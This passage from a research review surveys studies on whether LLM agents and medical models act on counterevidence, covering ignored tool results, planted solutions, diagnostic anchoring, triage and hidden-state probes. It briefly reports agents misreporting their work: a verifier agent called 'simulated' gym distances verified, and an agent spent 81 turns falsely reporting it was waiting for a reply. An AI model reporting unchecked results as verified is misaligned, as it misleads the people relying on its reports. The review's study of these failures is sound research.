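The right answer also depends on the question. If a user asks what dose the document gives, the model should report 300 mg even if the figure looks like a misprint. If the user asks how much a patient can safely take, the model should not repeat that figure as fact. In both cases it should point out that the figure is ten times the limit it learned in training, so the user can check the dose before anyone relies on it.

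## Do agents act on signs that they are wrong?

An agent gathers much of its evidence from the tools it calls. Researchers call the record of its steps a trace. Evidence of a mistake usually appears in the trace as one tool result or message among many, with nothing to mark it as important. For a clinical agent, it might be one laboratory value among dozens.

Signs that something is wrong take several forms. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when not to act. In one example, a user asks an agent to forward the confirmation of a 2 pm meeting, but the calendar shows the meeting at 3 pm. *When Tools Fail* (2026) describes a tool that returned corrupted weather data. One model noticed and called the tool again, while another passed the bad data on to later steps.

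Sometimes the sign of an error is that something expected is missing. In a run from *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a file-search tool stopped working partway through. Qwen 3.6 27B got empty results but kept calling the same tool for five steps, reasoning at one point that the file's name might have a numeric suffix. One empty result is weak evidence of a broken tool, but each additional one makes that explanation more likely. *Agon* (2026) reports that an automated research system failed to notice that a robot had never touched its target in 1,280 trials. Every trial had produced a normal completion message, so no single message looked wrong.

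### Results that research agents never used

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, had a known procedure. Others, such as identifying an unknown molecule from its spectra, required the agent to form and test hypotheses. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

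The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the hypotheses, tests, evidence and judgments in a sample of 626 traces. The model also linked these items, for example by connecting a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicted. The researchers then searched the resulting diagrams for predefined patterns. In 68 percent of traces, the agent collected evidence that it never used. In 26 percent, evidence led the agent to revise a hypothesis.

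The paper's abstract describes the first figure as evidence being "ignored in 68% of traces", which is easy to misread. The coding treats every tool result as evidence, whether or not it counts against anything, and includes a trace if even one result goes unused. If a trace has 20 tool results and the agent uses each independently with a probability of 95 percent, the chance that at least one goes unused is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. An agent could therefore produce a figure close to 68 percent while using nearly everything it found.

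The results support this reading. The rate was highest in workflow tasks (82 percent), where many results need no interpretation, and lowest in hypothesis-driven tasks (60 percent). Among the models, it was highest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best overall and made the most tool calls.

| Pattern in the trace | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left some evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
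| Revised a hypothesis because of evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |

The 26 percent figure is a share of all traces, including those where nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis and a revision would have been a mistake, so the third row of the table is a better measure of how often agents disregarded counterevidence. That row probably misses contradictions that the agent never mentioned, because the coding allowed only links that the text explicitly supported. The rates for individual models are also uncertain, since the text of the paper's appendix reports revisions in only 4 percent of Claude's traces and 1 percent of GPT-4o's.

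Three experts checked the coding of 25 traces and agreed with Claude's labels and links 95.7 percent of the time. This suggests that most of the links were right, but it is weaker evidence that none were missing. Claude had instructions to omit any link it was unsure of, and each omission could make a result look unused. In one of the paper's examples, an agent obtained a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one. It later wrote "Looking back at the isomers list" and decided to focus on one type of candidate. The agent used the list, though badly, but the coding counts it as never used.

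### An answer that the agent had already ruled out

Another of the paper's examples is a clear failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule and proposed an isopropyl ester. An isopropyl group contains two identical methyl groups with six hydrogen atoms in total, so a simulated spectrum of the proposed molecule had a signal from six hydrogens. The measured spectrum had a signal in nearly the same place, but it came from only three hydrogens.

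Claude noticed the mismatch and wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester". After one more tool call, it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer anyway, on the grounds that simulations are approximate.

That was a poor reason to dismiss the evidence. A simulation can easily put a signal in slightly the wrong place, but the number of hydrogens follows from the molecule's structure. A signal from three hydrogens is very unlikely if the molecule has an isopropyl group, so it should have greatly lowered Claude's confidence. The evidence Claude cited in favour, such as four hydrogens on an aromatic ring, would also fit related molecules. Claude found the counterevidence and noticed the conflict, and its only mistake was in how it weighed the two sides.

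### Starting from another agent's work

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether a good start would help. They repeated the tool calls from the first steps of an earlier run on the same task and let a new agent continue from there. In a machine-learning workflow, one or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate. When the task was to identify molecules or ions, or to plan a chemical synthesis, success rose only when the agent received all but the last one or two steps.

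Late steps from failed runs cut the success rate to 12 percent or less on the tasks with unknown molecules and ions, so agents rarely recovered from a mistaken line of reasoning. In the ion tasks, the repeated steps also used up some of a limited sample, which may explain part of the drop.

According to the abstract, the faulty reasoning patterns persist even when agents receive nearly complete traces of successful runs. But this experiment measured whether agents succeeded and did not classify their reasoning, and nearly complete traces did make them succeed more often. The researchers also conclude that better scaffolds (the software that runs a model in a loop and manages its tools) cannot fix the problem alone. They tested only two simple scaffolds, too few to support that conclusion.

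### Contradicting evidence in failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence against agents' mistakes in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The runs came from two collections that other researchers published in 2025. For each run, a Claude model read the whole trace, identified the earliest error that led to the failure and recorded whether anything before the failure contradicted that error.

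In 68 of the runs, something did. The table shows how the agents responded.

| Response to the contradicting evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| An agent acknowledged it and went on unchanged | 19 |
| An agent received it but no agent mentioned it | 41 |
| No agent saw it | 1 |

In one of the 19 runs, an agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

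Agents also struggled to recover after signs of a problem appeared. They responded to these signs in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the mistake, so the agents soon returned to the same loop.

The paper opens with an example from another collection, in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Two earlier observations contained evidence of the mistake. The continued lack of a reply was also evidence, because the right person would have been more likely to have replied as time passed.

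The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents use such evidence successfully. Suppose that 1,000 runs contain evidence against an error. Agents act on it in 700 runs, of which 95 percent succeed, and the other 300 runs all fail. Of the 335 failures, agents acted on the evidence in only 35, or about 10 percent. That is about the same share as the 7 in 68 that Wang and colleagues found, even though the agents in this example acted on the evidence in 70 percent of all runs.

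In about 16 of the 95 runs, the main agent had no chance to recover because a model provider's content filter stopped it. The surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

No human checked the coding in this study, and the traces were annotated with the failure of each run already known, which may have made contradictions easier to spot than they were during the run. Human labels, available for 88 of the runs, give some support for where the annotator placed the errors. In 59 percent of those runs, it placed the start of the error within one step of the step that people had marked as decisive, although the people were answering a slightly different question. The section on measurement covers the reliability of model-made annotations in general.

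### Solutions left in plain sight

An experiment can avoid studying only failures. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues put complete solutions where agents would come across them. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs to fix), the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld (everyday tasks such as managing emails and calendars), it was a command described in its help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

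The agents used gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 or fine-tuned versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning. The table gives the range across models.

| Benchmark | Agent saw the solution | Agent opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% of runs |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% of runs | 6–17% of runs |
| AppWorld | over 90% of runs | under 7% of runs |

The gap was widest for GLM-4.7 on AppWorld, where it saw the command in every run and called it in 0.3 percent.

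On Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 is an exception to the abstract's statement that even the best configurations ignore the solutions they discover in most trials. It saw the solution in 78.6 percent of runs and used it in 49.9 percent, which is nearly two thirds of the runs in which it saw the solution.

A planted solution also differs from counterevidence in that it does not show that the agent is wrong. An agent with a workable plan can finish the task without it. The experiment therefore tests whether agents notice and pursue useful information they were not looking for, which is only part of correcting a mistake.

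The agents may also have been following a rule against cheating, since someone told to solve a problem might reasonably think they shouldn't open a file of answers. Engländer and colleagues used GLM-4.7 to analyze what agents wrote after seeing a solution they did not use. They found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and in at most 4.9 percent of cases the agent stated a preference for its own approach. In at least half of the cases on every benchmark, the agent never mentioned the solution. These results don't fully rule out the cheating explanation, because an agent can follow a rule without writing it down.

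Two other facts make it unlikely that agents on Terminal-Bench left the solution unused because they were following rules. The standard prompt told them to investigate every file they found, so an agent that didn't open the solution disobeyed an instruction. When the researchers named the file "README.md", which programmers routinely open, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5 percent of runs, compared with 37.1 percent when it was named "solution.sh". AppWorld had no such checks, so its very low rates could partly reflect a reluctance to cheat.

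Agents used the solution file more often when they reasoned more. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used it in 11 percent of runs with low reasoning effort and 37 percent with high effort. The rate rose to 53 percent when a message sent just after the agent saw the file prompted it to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant. This suggests that many agents could have used the file but did not stop to think about it. An ordinary user could not time such a message, because they would not know when the agent had found something important.

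Adding a file-editing tool had the opposite effect. On SWE-Bench Verified, it cut gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution from 17 to 11 percent in one scaffold and from 16 to 8 percent in another, although the agents solved more tasks with the tool. This contradicts the paper's claim that agents perform best in the configurations that make them most curious. Engländer and colleagues also tried three ways of training a model to use unexpected information, and none worked.

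### Results from later models

Newer models outperform those tested in the first and third studies. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests whether models can work out the laws of unfamiliar simulated worlds. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 26 percent of attempts and GPT-5.5 in 22 percent, while gpt-oss-120b never succeeded. These scores are a reason to be cautious about applying the earlier results to current agents, although they do not measure how models treat counterevidence.

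Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, analysed the records of agents that had ten hours to improve a small language model. For each agent, they calculated the share of contradicted ideas that it later repaired or explained. This measure is more direct than the 26 percent figure because it counts only cases where there was something to revise.

| Model | Contradicted ideas repaired or explained | Runs with a score |
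|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 67% | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 62% | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 43% | 12 |

With so few runs, the ranking means little. The measure also gives no credit to an agent that drops a refuted idea without explaining why the idea failed, even if dropping it was sensible. Agents therefore probably responded to contradictions more often than these figures show.

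The agents were less careful with results that seemed to support them. In a contest to train a language model faster, only 16 percent of the experiments that agents called improvements really beat the best result so far. Repeating the same experiment changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did, so many apparent gains were due to chance. Even so, 60 percent of follow-up experiments built on an improvement that was not real. In a chip-design task, 29 percent of the experiments that agents called improvements were real improvements, compared with 31 percent of those on which the agent gave no verdict.

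The newest models also have trouble choosing what to change. In *Unsatz*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) gave nine models 80 simulated systems, such as two populations competing for hidden resources. The models ran experiments on a limited budget, proposed equations and had to predict how each system would behave in new situations. GPT 6 Astra solved 48 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while the other seven solved 17 to 24 each.

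In 268 of the 490 failed investigations, the agent had collected enough data to succeed if it had found the right form of equation. Agents tended to choose revisions that fitted their existing data more closely over revisions that predicted better. In one case, a DeepSeek model reduced the error on its existing data by 76 percent, but its new equations failed completely on starting conditions outside the range it had explored. The agent had responded to the mismatch, but its revision did not capture how the system worked.

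An agent can also miss counterevidence because it never looks for any. In *K-Bench* (2026), which uses real requests to scientific agents, Claude Opus 5 averaged 23.9 checks per run and Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.58. GPT-5.6 Sol used a source-checking tool in 34 percent of runs, and Gemini 3.6 Flash never did.

### Making agents keep track of their beliefs

One remedy is to make the agent write down its beliefs and link each change in them to evidence. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that an agent given only a planning method formed hypotheses and tested them, but never explicitly stated a belief and updated it. A protocol that required these steps produced a record of which evidence had changed each belief. The record makes bad revisions easier to find, but it does not ensure that the agent weighs evidence correctly.

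Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, go further and limit which beliefs an agent may act on. Suppose an agent assumes that a compound is stable up to 120 °C, then heats it to 100 °C and finds that it has decomposed. The system handles the surprise in three stages:

1. It proposes a rule that can be tested, such as "heating this compound above 80 °C decomposes it". The observation that prompted the rule is not enough to establish it.
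2. It allows the rule to guide actions only after enough separate tests have supported it.
3. If a later result contradicts the rule, it narrows the rule to the cases where the evidence still supports it. It suspends a rule that no longer has enough support, and retires one if repeated counterexamples leave it with none.

On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a system that learns and revises rules raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 42.5 to 66.4 percent and GPT-5.4's from 44.8 to 76.1 percent, compared with a version that could not use learned rules. Much of the gain may have come from learning rules rather than revising them, since ALFWorld's rules stay the same and mostly match what models already expect. A test on MiniGrid is more relevant to counterevidence because the environment changed without warning. The system revised its outdated rules and recovered.

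The models' weights stayed fixed, so all of these gains came from the scaffold. This weakens the conclusion by Ríos-García and colleagues that scaffolds alone cannot fix how agents handle evidence. However, neither the ALFWorld scores nor the recovery on MiniGrid measures how often an agent would still keep a belief after it has been refuted.

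## Do medical models catch the decisive finding?

Diagnosis is a good test of how models treat counterevidence because most of a patient's findings may fit a common illness while one points to something rare or dangerous. Reviewers can also mark the finding that should decide the case. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of a 56-year-old man who was slowly losing hearing in one ear. The early findings, such as a dull, thick eardrum, fit an ordinary build-up of fluid. Then a tissue sample showed branching fungal threads, which meant he had a fungus ball in his middle ear.

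Doctors can miss such a finding through anchoring, which means holding on to a first hypothesis despite later evidence against it, or through satisfaction of search, which means ending the search after finding one diagnosis. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) traces the first term to Pat Croskerry's work on diagnostic errors and the second to a 1990 study of radiologists. An anchored doctor may read the tissue report and discount it, while a doctor who has stopped searching never orders the test. Models also defend their earlier answers outside medicine, but keeping a first diagnosis is a mistake only if later findings should have changed it.

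### Rating urgency during a conversation

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six models on triage, in which a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs care. The models read 425 conversations that software had generated from hospital records and 50 that emergency clinicians had written. Each model rated the patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5 at five points in the conversation. The first rating came after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming), and the others came after 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the remaining turns.

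Later turns can change the correct rating. For example, under the rules in the prompt, an adult at level 3 moves up to level 2 if their heart rate is above 100. Yet ratings did not improve significantly with the extra conversation, and some models' ratings got worse.

The study scored ratings with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the correct levels and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The metric weights each error by the square of its size, so confusing level 1 with level 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing it with level 2. The table compares scores on 425 completed records with scores on 50 of the generated conversations, where the reader could choose when to commit to a rating.

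| Reader | Completed record | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Three expert clinicians | not tested | 0.89 to 0.94 |

The clinicians' scores show that the conversations contained enough information to judge urgency. Clinicians tended to wait for later turns, while most models settled on an answer by the halfway point. The clinicians might do less well with real patients, because the software that wrote the conversations worked from cases with known urgency levels and may have included clearer clues than patients give. Srirag and colleagues cite studies in which nurses misjudged urgency in American emergency departments.

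The gap between the two columns helps reconcile these results with reports of strong diagnostic performance. Srirag and colleagues say that earlier triage studies used completed records and found that models performed close to physicians. They list a 2026 study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues among the evaluations that used such records. In a completed record, a nurse has already decided what to ask and what to write down. Kesmen and colleagues, however, cite a 2026 evaluation with much worse performance, in which ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 52 percent of cases that physicians considered emergencies.

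### Content or position?

The models might have relied on the chief complaint because it came first or because of what it said. To separate these explanations, Srirag and colleagues edited the conversations. When they deleted the first four turns, agreement changed by 0.02 to 0.21 at the first checkpoint, and the effect persisted at later checkpoints. When they moved those turns to the end, every model's score returned to its usual level once those turns appeared. Deleting turns from the first half of the remaining conversation made almost no difference.

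The chief complaint therefore mattered mainly for its content. The paper calls this anchoring, but a model that relies just as heavily on the complaint when it comes last is giving too little weight to everything else, rather than too much to what it read first. Order did have some effect, because shuffling the turns changed the scores even at the last checkpoint, though this may be partly because a shuffled conversation is harder to follow.

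Missing the later evidence does not seem to be the main problem. Without the opening turns, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 agreed on an average of 3.8 warning signs in each of the most urgent generated cases and 1.8 in each of the least urgent. But in the four open models, the typical probability assigned to the correct urgency level fell during the conversation to between 16 and 48 percent of its starting value. The fall could simply mean that the models grew surer of ratings that were already wrong. The study measured warning signs and probabilities in different models, so it does not show both results in any one model.

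With reasoning mode enabled, the smaller Gemma model did slightly better, and the four larger models did worse.

### Answering before the decisive finding

Feng and colleagues tested more directly whether models wait for the finding that should decide a case. They turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 findings each, with ten possible diagnoses. After each finding, the model had to give a final diagnosis or wait for more evidence.

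Three AI models marked the first finding after which only one diagnosis remained possible, and the researchers kept a case only if all three agreed. This finding was the 21st on average. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds checked 200 cases, and a majority considered the annotation accurate in 94 percent of them.

All nine models in the main test often answered too early or waited too long. Qwen3 8B answered before the decisive finding in 99 percent of cases and Kimi K2.5 in 16 percent, but Kimi gave no answer in about a third. Reasoning made early answers far more common in six of the seven models tested with it, and the seventh, Qwen3 8B, was already near the maximum. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered early in 97 percent of cases, up from 25 percent, and the share of its answers that were right fell from 71 to 29 percent. The prompt may have contributed to the early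 answers, because it told models to answer "as soon as" the evidence ruled out the alternatives.

Models usually recognised the decisive finding if they saw it. When a model had answered early, the researchers showed it the findings up to and including the decisive one. That last finding raised the probability of the correct diagnosis by 25 to 33 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Blocking early answers also helped. Qwen3.8-27B was right in 47 percent of the 384 cases it had answered early, and in 83 percent when it had to wait for the decisive finding. A hospital could not copy this method exactly, because it requires knowing in advance which finding is decisive.

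### Misleading findings before and after the decisive one

Misleading evidence may still sway a model that has read the decisive finding. For 318 cases, Feng and colleagues wrote weak and strong versions of a finding that favoured a wrong diagnosis. They inserted this misleading finding early in the case, just before the decisive finding or just after it.

One patient was a woman with infertility. An X-ray showed dye passing from her reproductive tract into her bowel, which revealed an abnormal passage between the two. The inserted finding, an inflamed cervix, supports a diagnosis of chronic cervicitis, but cervicitis cannot explain the dye in her bowel.

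The strong version raised belief in the wrong diagnosis by a median of 20 percentage points more than the weak version when inserted early, 24 points more just before the decisive finding and 26 points more just after it. When inserted early, it also lowered diagnostic accuracy by 7 to 27 points in eight of the nine models. The exception was Qwen3 8B, which usually answered so early that little could change. After the models had seen all the evidence, belief in the wrong diagnosis was still 4 to 13 points higher.

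When the misleading finding came after the decisive one, the strong version made models 4 to 18 percentage points less likely to end with the correct diagnosis ranked first. All these figures compare strong with weak misleading evidence, so they probably understate the effect of adding a strong misleading finding to an unaltered case.

This is the clearest failure with rare evidence in these studies, but the models may be giving the decisive finding too little weight rather than overreacting to the misleading one. Suppose the decisive finding should leave the wrong diagnosis with a probability of 0.5 percent, and the misleading finding is five times as likely if that diagnosis is right as if it is wrong. The misleading finding should then raise that probability to about 2.5 percent. A model that had left it at 10 percent would be correct to raise it to 36 percent. The models that waited for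 the decisive finding gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of only 70 to 86 percent, so underweighting that finding probably explains part of the result.

### Checking a diagnosis before accepting it

Feng and colleagues also built a system that checks each proposed diagnosis. The system first retrieves reference notes on the findings that distinguish similar illnesses. The model proposes a diagnosis, and a separate call to the same model looks for gaps and quotes the findings that support the diagnosis. Software then checks whether the quotations appear in the patient's record. If any check fails, the system waits for the next finding.

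The table shows the percentage of all cases diagnosed correctly and the percentage in which a strong misleading finding led to the wrong diagnosis it favoured.

| Model | Correct, model alone | Correct, with checks | Misled, model alone | Misled, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34 | 85 | 27 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60 | 78 | 49 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61 | 76 | 54 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 68 | 66 | 16 |
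| Qwen3-32B | 51 | 63 | 33 | 6 |

Claude Opus 4.8's low score without the checks is misleading because it gave no answer in 60 percent of cases. It was right in about 85 percent of the cases it did answer. The checks helped mainly by getting it to answer more often. Claude was also one of the three models that marked the decisive findings, which may have given it an advantage.

In a test on 200 cases, removing the reference notes lowered each model's score by 9 to 14.5 points, and removing the second look at the diagnosis lowered it by 3.5 to 9 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from telling models which findings separate similar illnesses.

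### When the same findings arrive in a different order

The order of findings can change a model's diagnosis even when the findings stay the same. Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings that came before the decisive one, and the outcome changed in 29 to 53 percent of cases. Much of the change came from models answering early, because a model that stops after ten findings sees a different ten when the order changes. When a model reached the decisive finding in both orders, the outcome still changed in 6 to 21 percent of cases for eight of the nine models. The ninth, Qwen3 8B, rarely reached the decisive finding.

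Even this smaller effect may be partly due to general instability, since changing only the letters that labelled the ten diagnoses altered the outcome in 10 to 29 percent of cases.

The opening of a consultation has a clearer effect when a patient has two illnesses. In *CLIMB*, models interviewed simulated patients with one to four conditions and had to identify every condition from a list. Kesmen and colleagues created some patients with two equally severe illnesses and had GPT-5.6 interview each of them twice, opening with findings from a different illness each time. The model identified the illness that opened the consultation about twice as often as the other. Each illness opened one of the two interviews, so the difference can't be due to one illness being easier to identify.

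GPT-5.6 found the second illness more often when the opening hinted at it. When two of the opening symptoms fitted both illnesses instead of only the first, it found the second in 51 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent otherwise. But it named both illnesses in only 32 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent.

Satisfaction of search, or stopping too soon after a first finding, was not the main cause of the missed illnesses. If it had been, asking more questions should have helped. But when the researchers made GPT-5.6 continue for up to twenty questions, it identified an average of only 1.3 of the two illnesses, and the extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses.

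In one of the two collections of cases, GPT-5.6 did poorly even with the full record, naming exactly the right pair of illnesses for 10 percent of patients, compared with 6 percent after an interview. A simple statistical program recovered 79 to 99 percent of the complete sets of illnesses from the same records, but it had presumably learned from similar generated cases, and the language models had not. The scoring is also strict, since one extra diagnosis counts as a failure. The study did not compare the models with humans.

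### One leukaemia case from first visit to final diagnosis

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. Each case had three rounds: a first outpatient visit, a hospital stay with scans and biopsies, and a final round with genetic and molecular results. The models had to request each result, so they could miss a decisive finding by not requesting it.

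In one case, a 21-year-old woman had finished her first course of treatment for T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. In the first round, Mistral Large 3 diagnosed remission. It added that her minimal residual disease status, which shows whether a sensitive test can still detect leukaemia cells, "remains critical but is not yet provided".

By the final round, the model had the positive test result. The reference diagnosis was now a more specific subtype of the leukaemia with "molecular failure", meaning treatment had not cleared the disease at the molecular level. Mistral reported the positive test and a high risk of relapse, but wrote that this was "despite clinical remission". It also missed the subtype, so it got partial credit. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale made nearly the same mistakes.

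Mistral had identified the right test in advance and correctly interpreted the result as bad news, but it still described the patient as in remission. This was not strictly false, because leukaemia can be invisible under a microscope but detectable by a molecular test. Of the 30 models that were right about this patient in the first round, 18 were also right in the last round.

The study's overall evidence for anchoring is weaker than it looks. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66 percent were still not fully right at the end. But the last round required a much more precise diagnosis, and completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early mistakes. The paper compares the models' errors to those of inexperienced doctors, but no doctors took the test.

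There is better evidence that models stopped requesting results too soon. They obtained 57 percent of the available results in each of the first two rounds and 26 percent in the last, which contained the molecular results. Models that obtained more of the available results also tended to score higher, but this may be because stronger models do both.

### Similar patients with different illnesses

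*SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "contradictory evidence" in an unusual sense. It tests models on pairs of intensive-care patients. In some pairs, the patients have similar measurements but only one has a given illness. In others, the measurements differ but both patients have it. A model must judge both patients correctly to get credit, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

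GPT-4o scored 37 percent on the similar pairs and 30 percent on the dissimilar ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 31 and 28 percent. All 13 models were more likely to miss an illness than to report one that was absent. GPT-4o recognised 50 percent of the illnesses that were present and correctly rejected 85 percent of those that were absent.

Yu and colleagues sorted the errors by cause. In 34 percent, the model considered individual clues but did not combine them. In another 20 percent, its explanation included an important laboratory marker, but its decision did not take the marker into account.

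There are two reasons to treat these scores with caution. Mistral 7B reportedly got both patients right in 28 percent of dissimilar pairs, but its accuracy on individual patients in that task was only 16 percent. If both figures cover the same pairs, they can't both be correct, because individual accuracy would have to be at least 28 percent. The models were also given only the first 24 hours of measurements, while the diagnoses covered the whole stay, so some illnesses may not yet have been detectable.

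Small models can often combine findings sensibly. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, measured how combinations of findings changed the preferences of five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Medical reviewers judged 111 of 130 combinations clinically valid and 11 invalid. All 11 involved negated or absent findings. For example, the absence of recent travel increased support for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

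### Rare findings and rare illnesses

These studies reveal more about rare findings than about rare illnesses. Yu and colleagues excluded diagnoses with fewer than 100 intensive-care admissions. Feng and colleagues used case reports that include unusual illnesses, such as the fungus ball, but the correct diagnosis was always among the ten options. *CLIMB* also supplied a list. A doctor has to think of a fungus ball before looking for evidence of one, but a model choosing from a list doesn't have to think of it first.

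The blood-cancer test did require models to name the illness themselves, but many of its patients already had a known cancer or a history of one. None of these tests measures how often a model would suggest a rare illness in a patient who seems to have a common one.

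## Why do models miss or hide conflicts?

The three reasons that Kurfalı and Östling suggest for a model's silence about a contradiction are hypotheses about its internal state:

1. The model never represents the conflict. It processes both entries, but nothing in its internal state marks them as incompatible.
2. The model represents the conflict in its early layers and loses it in later ones.
3. The model still represents the conflict when it answers, but something else outweighs it, such as repetition, position or language.

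They present these as plans for future work, not findings. Other researchers have looked for relevant evidence in the internal states of models, mostly small open ones, because outsiders cannot inspect those of commercial models.

### Looking for conflicts in hidden states

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. If a model represents conflicts, its hidden states should differ systematically between texts with a conflict and texts without one.

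A linear probe tests for such a difference. It is a simple classifier that researchers train separately, while the model itself stays fixed. The probe multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(conflict) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples, then test the probe on new texts. Training one probe per layer shows at which layer the information becomes readable.

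Yang and colleagues did this with their ContextConflict collection. Besides the temporal, ambiguity and granularity items, it has misinformation items, which include false evidence; inferential items, which conflict only after the reader combines several statements; and perspective items, which contain opposing opinions. About 70 percent of the items come unchanged from existing datasets. GPT-5 added conflicting evidence or dates to the rest.

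The inferential, misinformation and temporal items each have one right answer. The other three types call for a summary that covers all the evidence, and the score measures how unevenly the summary draws on it. The score is 0 if every piece contributes equally and 100 if only one contributes. With two pieces, a score of 30 means that they contributed 65 and 35 percent.

| Model | Inferential (% right) | Misinformation (% right) | Temporal (% right) | Ambiguity (imbalance) | Granularity (imbalance) | Perspective (imbalance) |
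|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 61.5 | 68.0 | 26.1 | 20.2 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.3 | 54.6 | 61.9 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4 | 38.6 | 65.7 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 33.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.1 | 51.4 | 64.5 | 31.9 | 23.8 | 31.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.7 | 51.8 | 63.2 | 39.8 | 21.8 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.4 | 46.0 | 49.7 | 27.7 | 30.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 | 27.5 | 19.5 | 41.5 | 34.4 | 36.9 |

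Every model got fewer than half of the inferential items right, but some of the reference answers they missed may be debatable. In one item, models must judge whether the hypothesis that the Czech conductor Miroslav Venhoda loved music is true, false or uncertain, and may answer "uncertain" only if the evidence leads to conflicting results. The reference answer is "uncertain", but none of the evidence implies that he disliked music. One statement is merely that scholars of chant can have historical or religious motives.

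Yang and colleagues probed Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. They paired each text with a version that had no conflict, then measured how often a probe gave the conflicting text a higher score than a conflict-free one. For most types of conflict, probes on Llama's middle and late layers did so more than 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Temporal and ambiguity conflicts became detectable in the earliest layers, and inferential and misinformation conflicts in later ones. Perspective conflicts were easiest to detect in the middle layers.

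The experiment by Yang and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that models have a strong internal awareness of conflicts. They made the conflict-free versions by deleting the evidence on one side, so those versions are shorter and contain fewer pieces of evidence. A probe could do well by measuring length alone. In the pumping station's file, for example, the version with the conflict had twenty-one entries and the version without it had twenty.

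Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because the probes did little better than chance on one group of shortened texts. These were news articles from the website AllSides that describe the same event from different political angles without directly contradicting each other.

That result is also the closest the study comes to evidence for the first hypothesis, that models never represent some conflicts. But the evidence is weak, because a linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, and two articles that stress different facts may both be true.

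Even a probe that detects real conflicts would not show that the model uses this information. Hidden states contain a lot of information that doesn't affect a particular answer. For example, a probe might detect whether the maintenance file uses British or American spelling, but the spelling has no effect on the model's verdict on the valve. To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

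### Does the conflict disappear in later layers?

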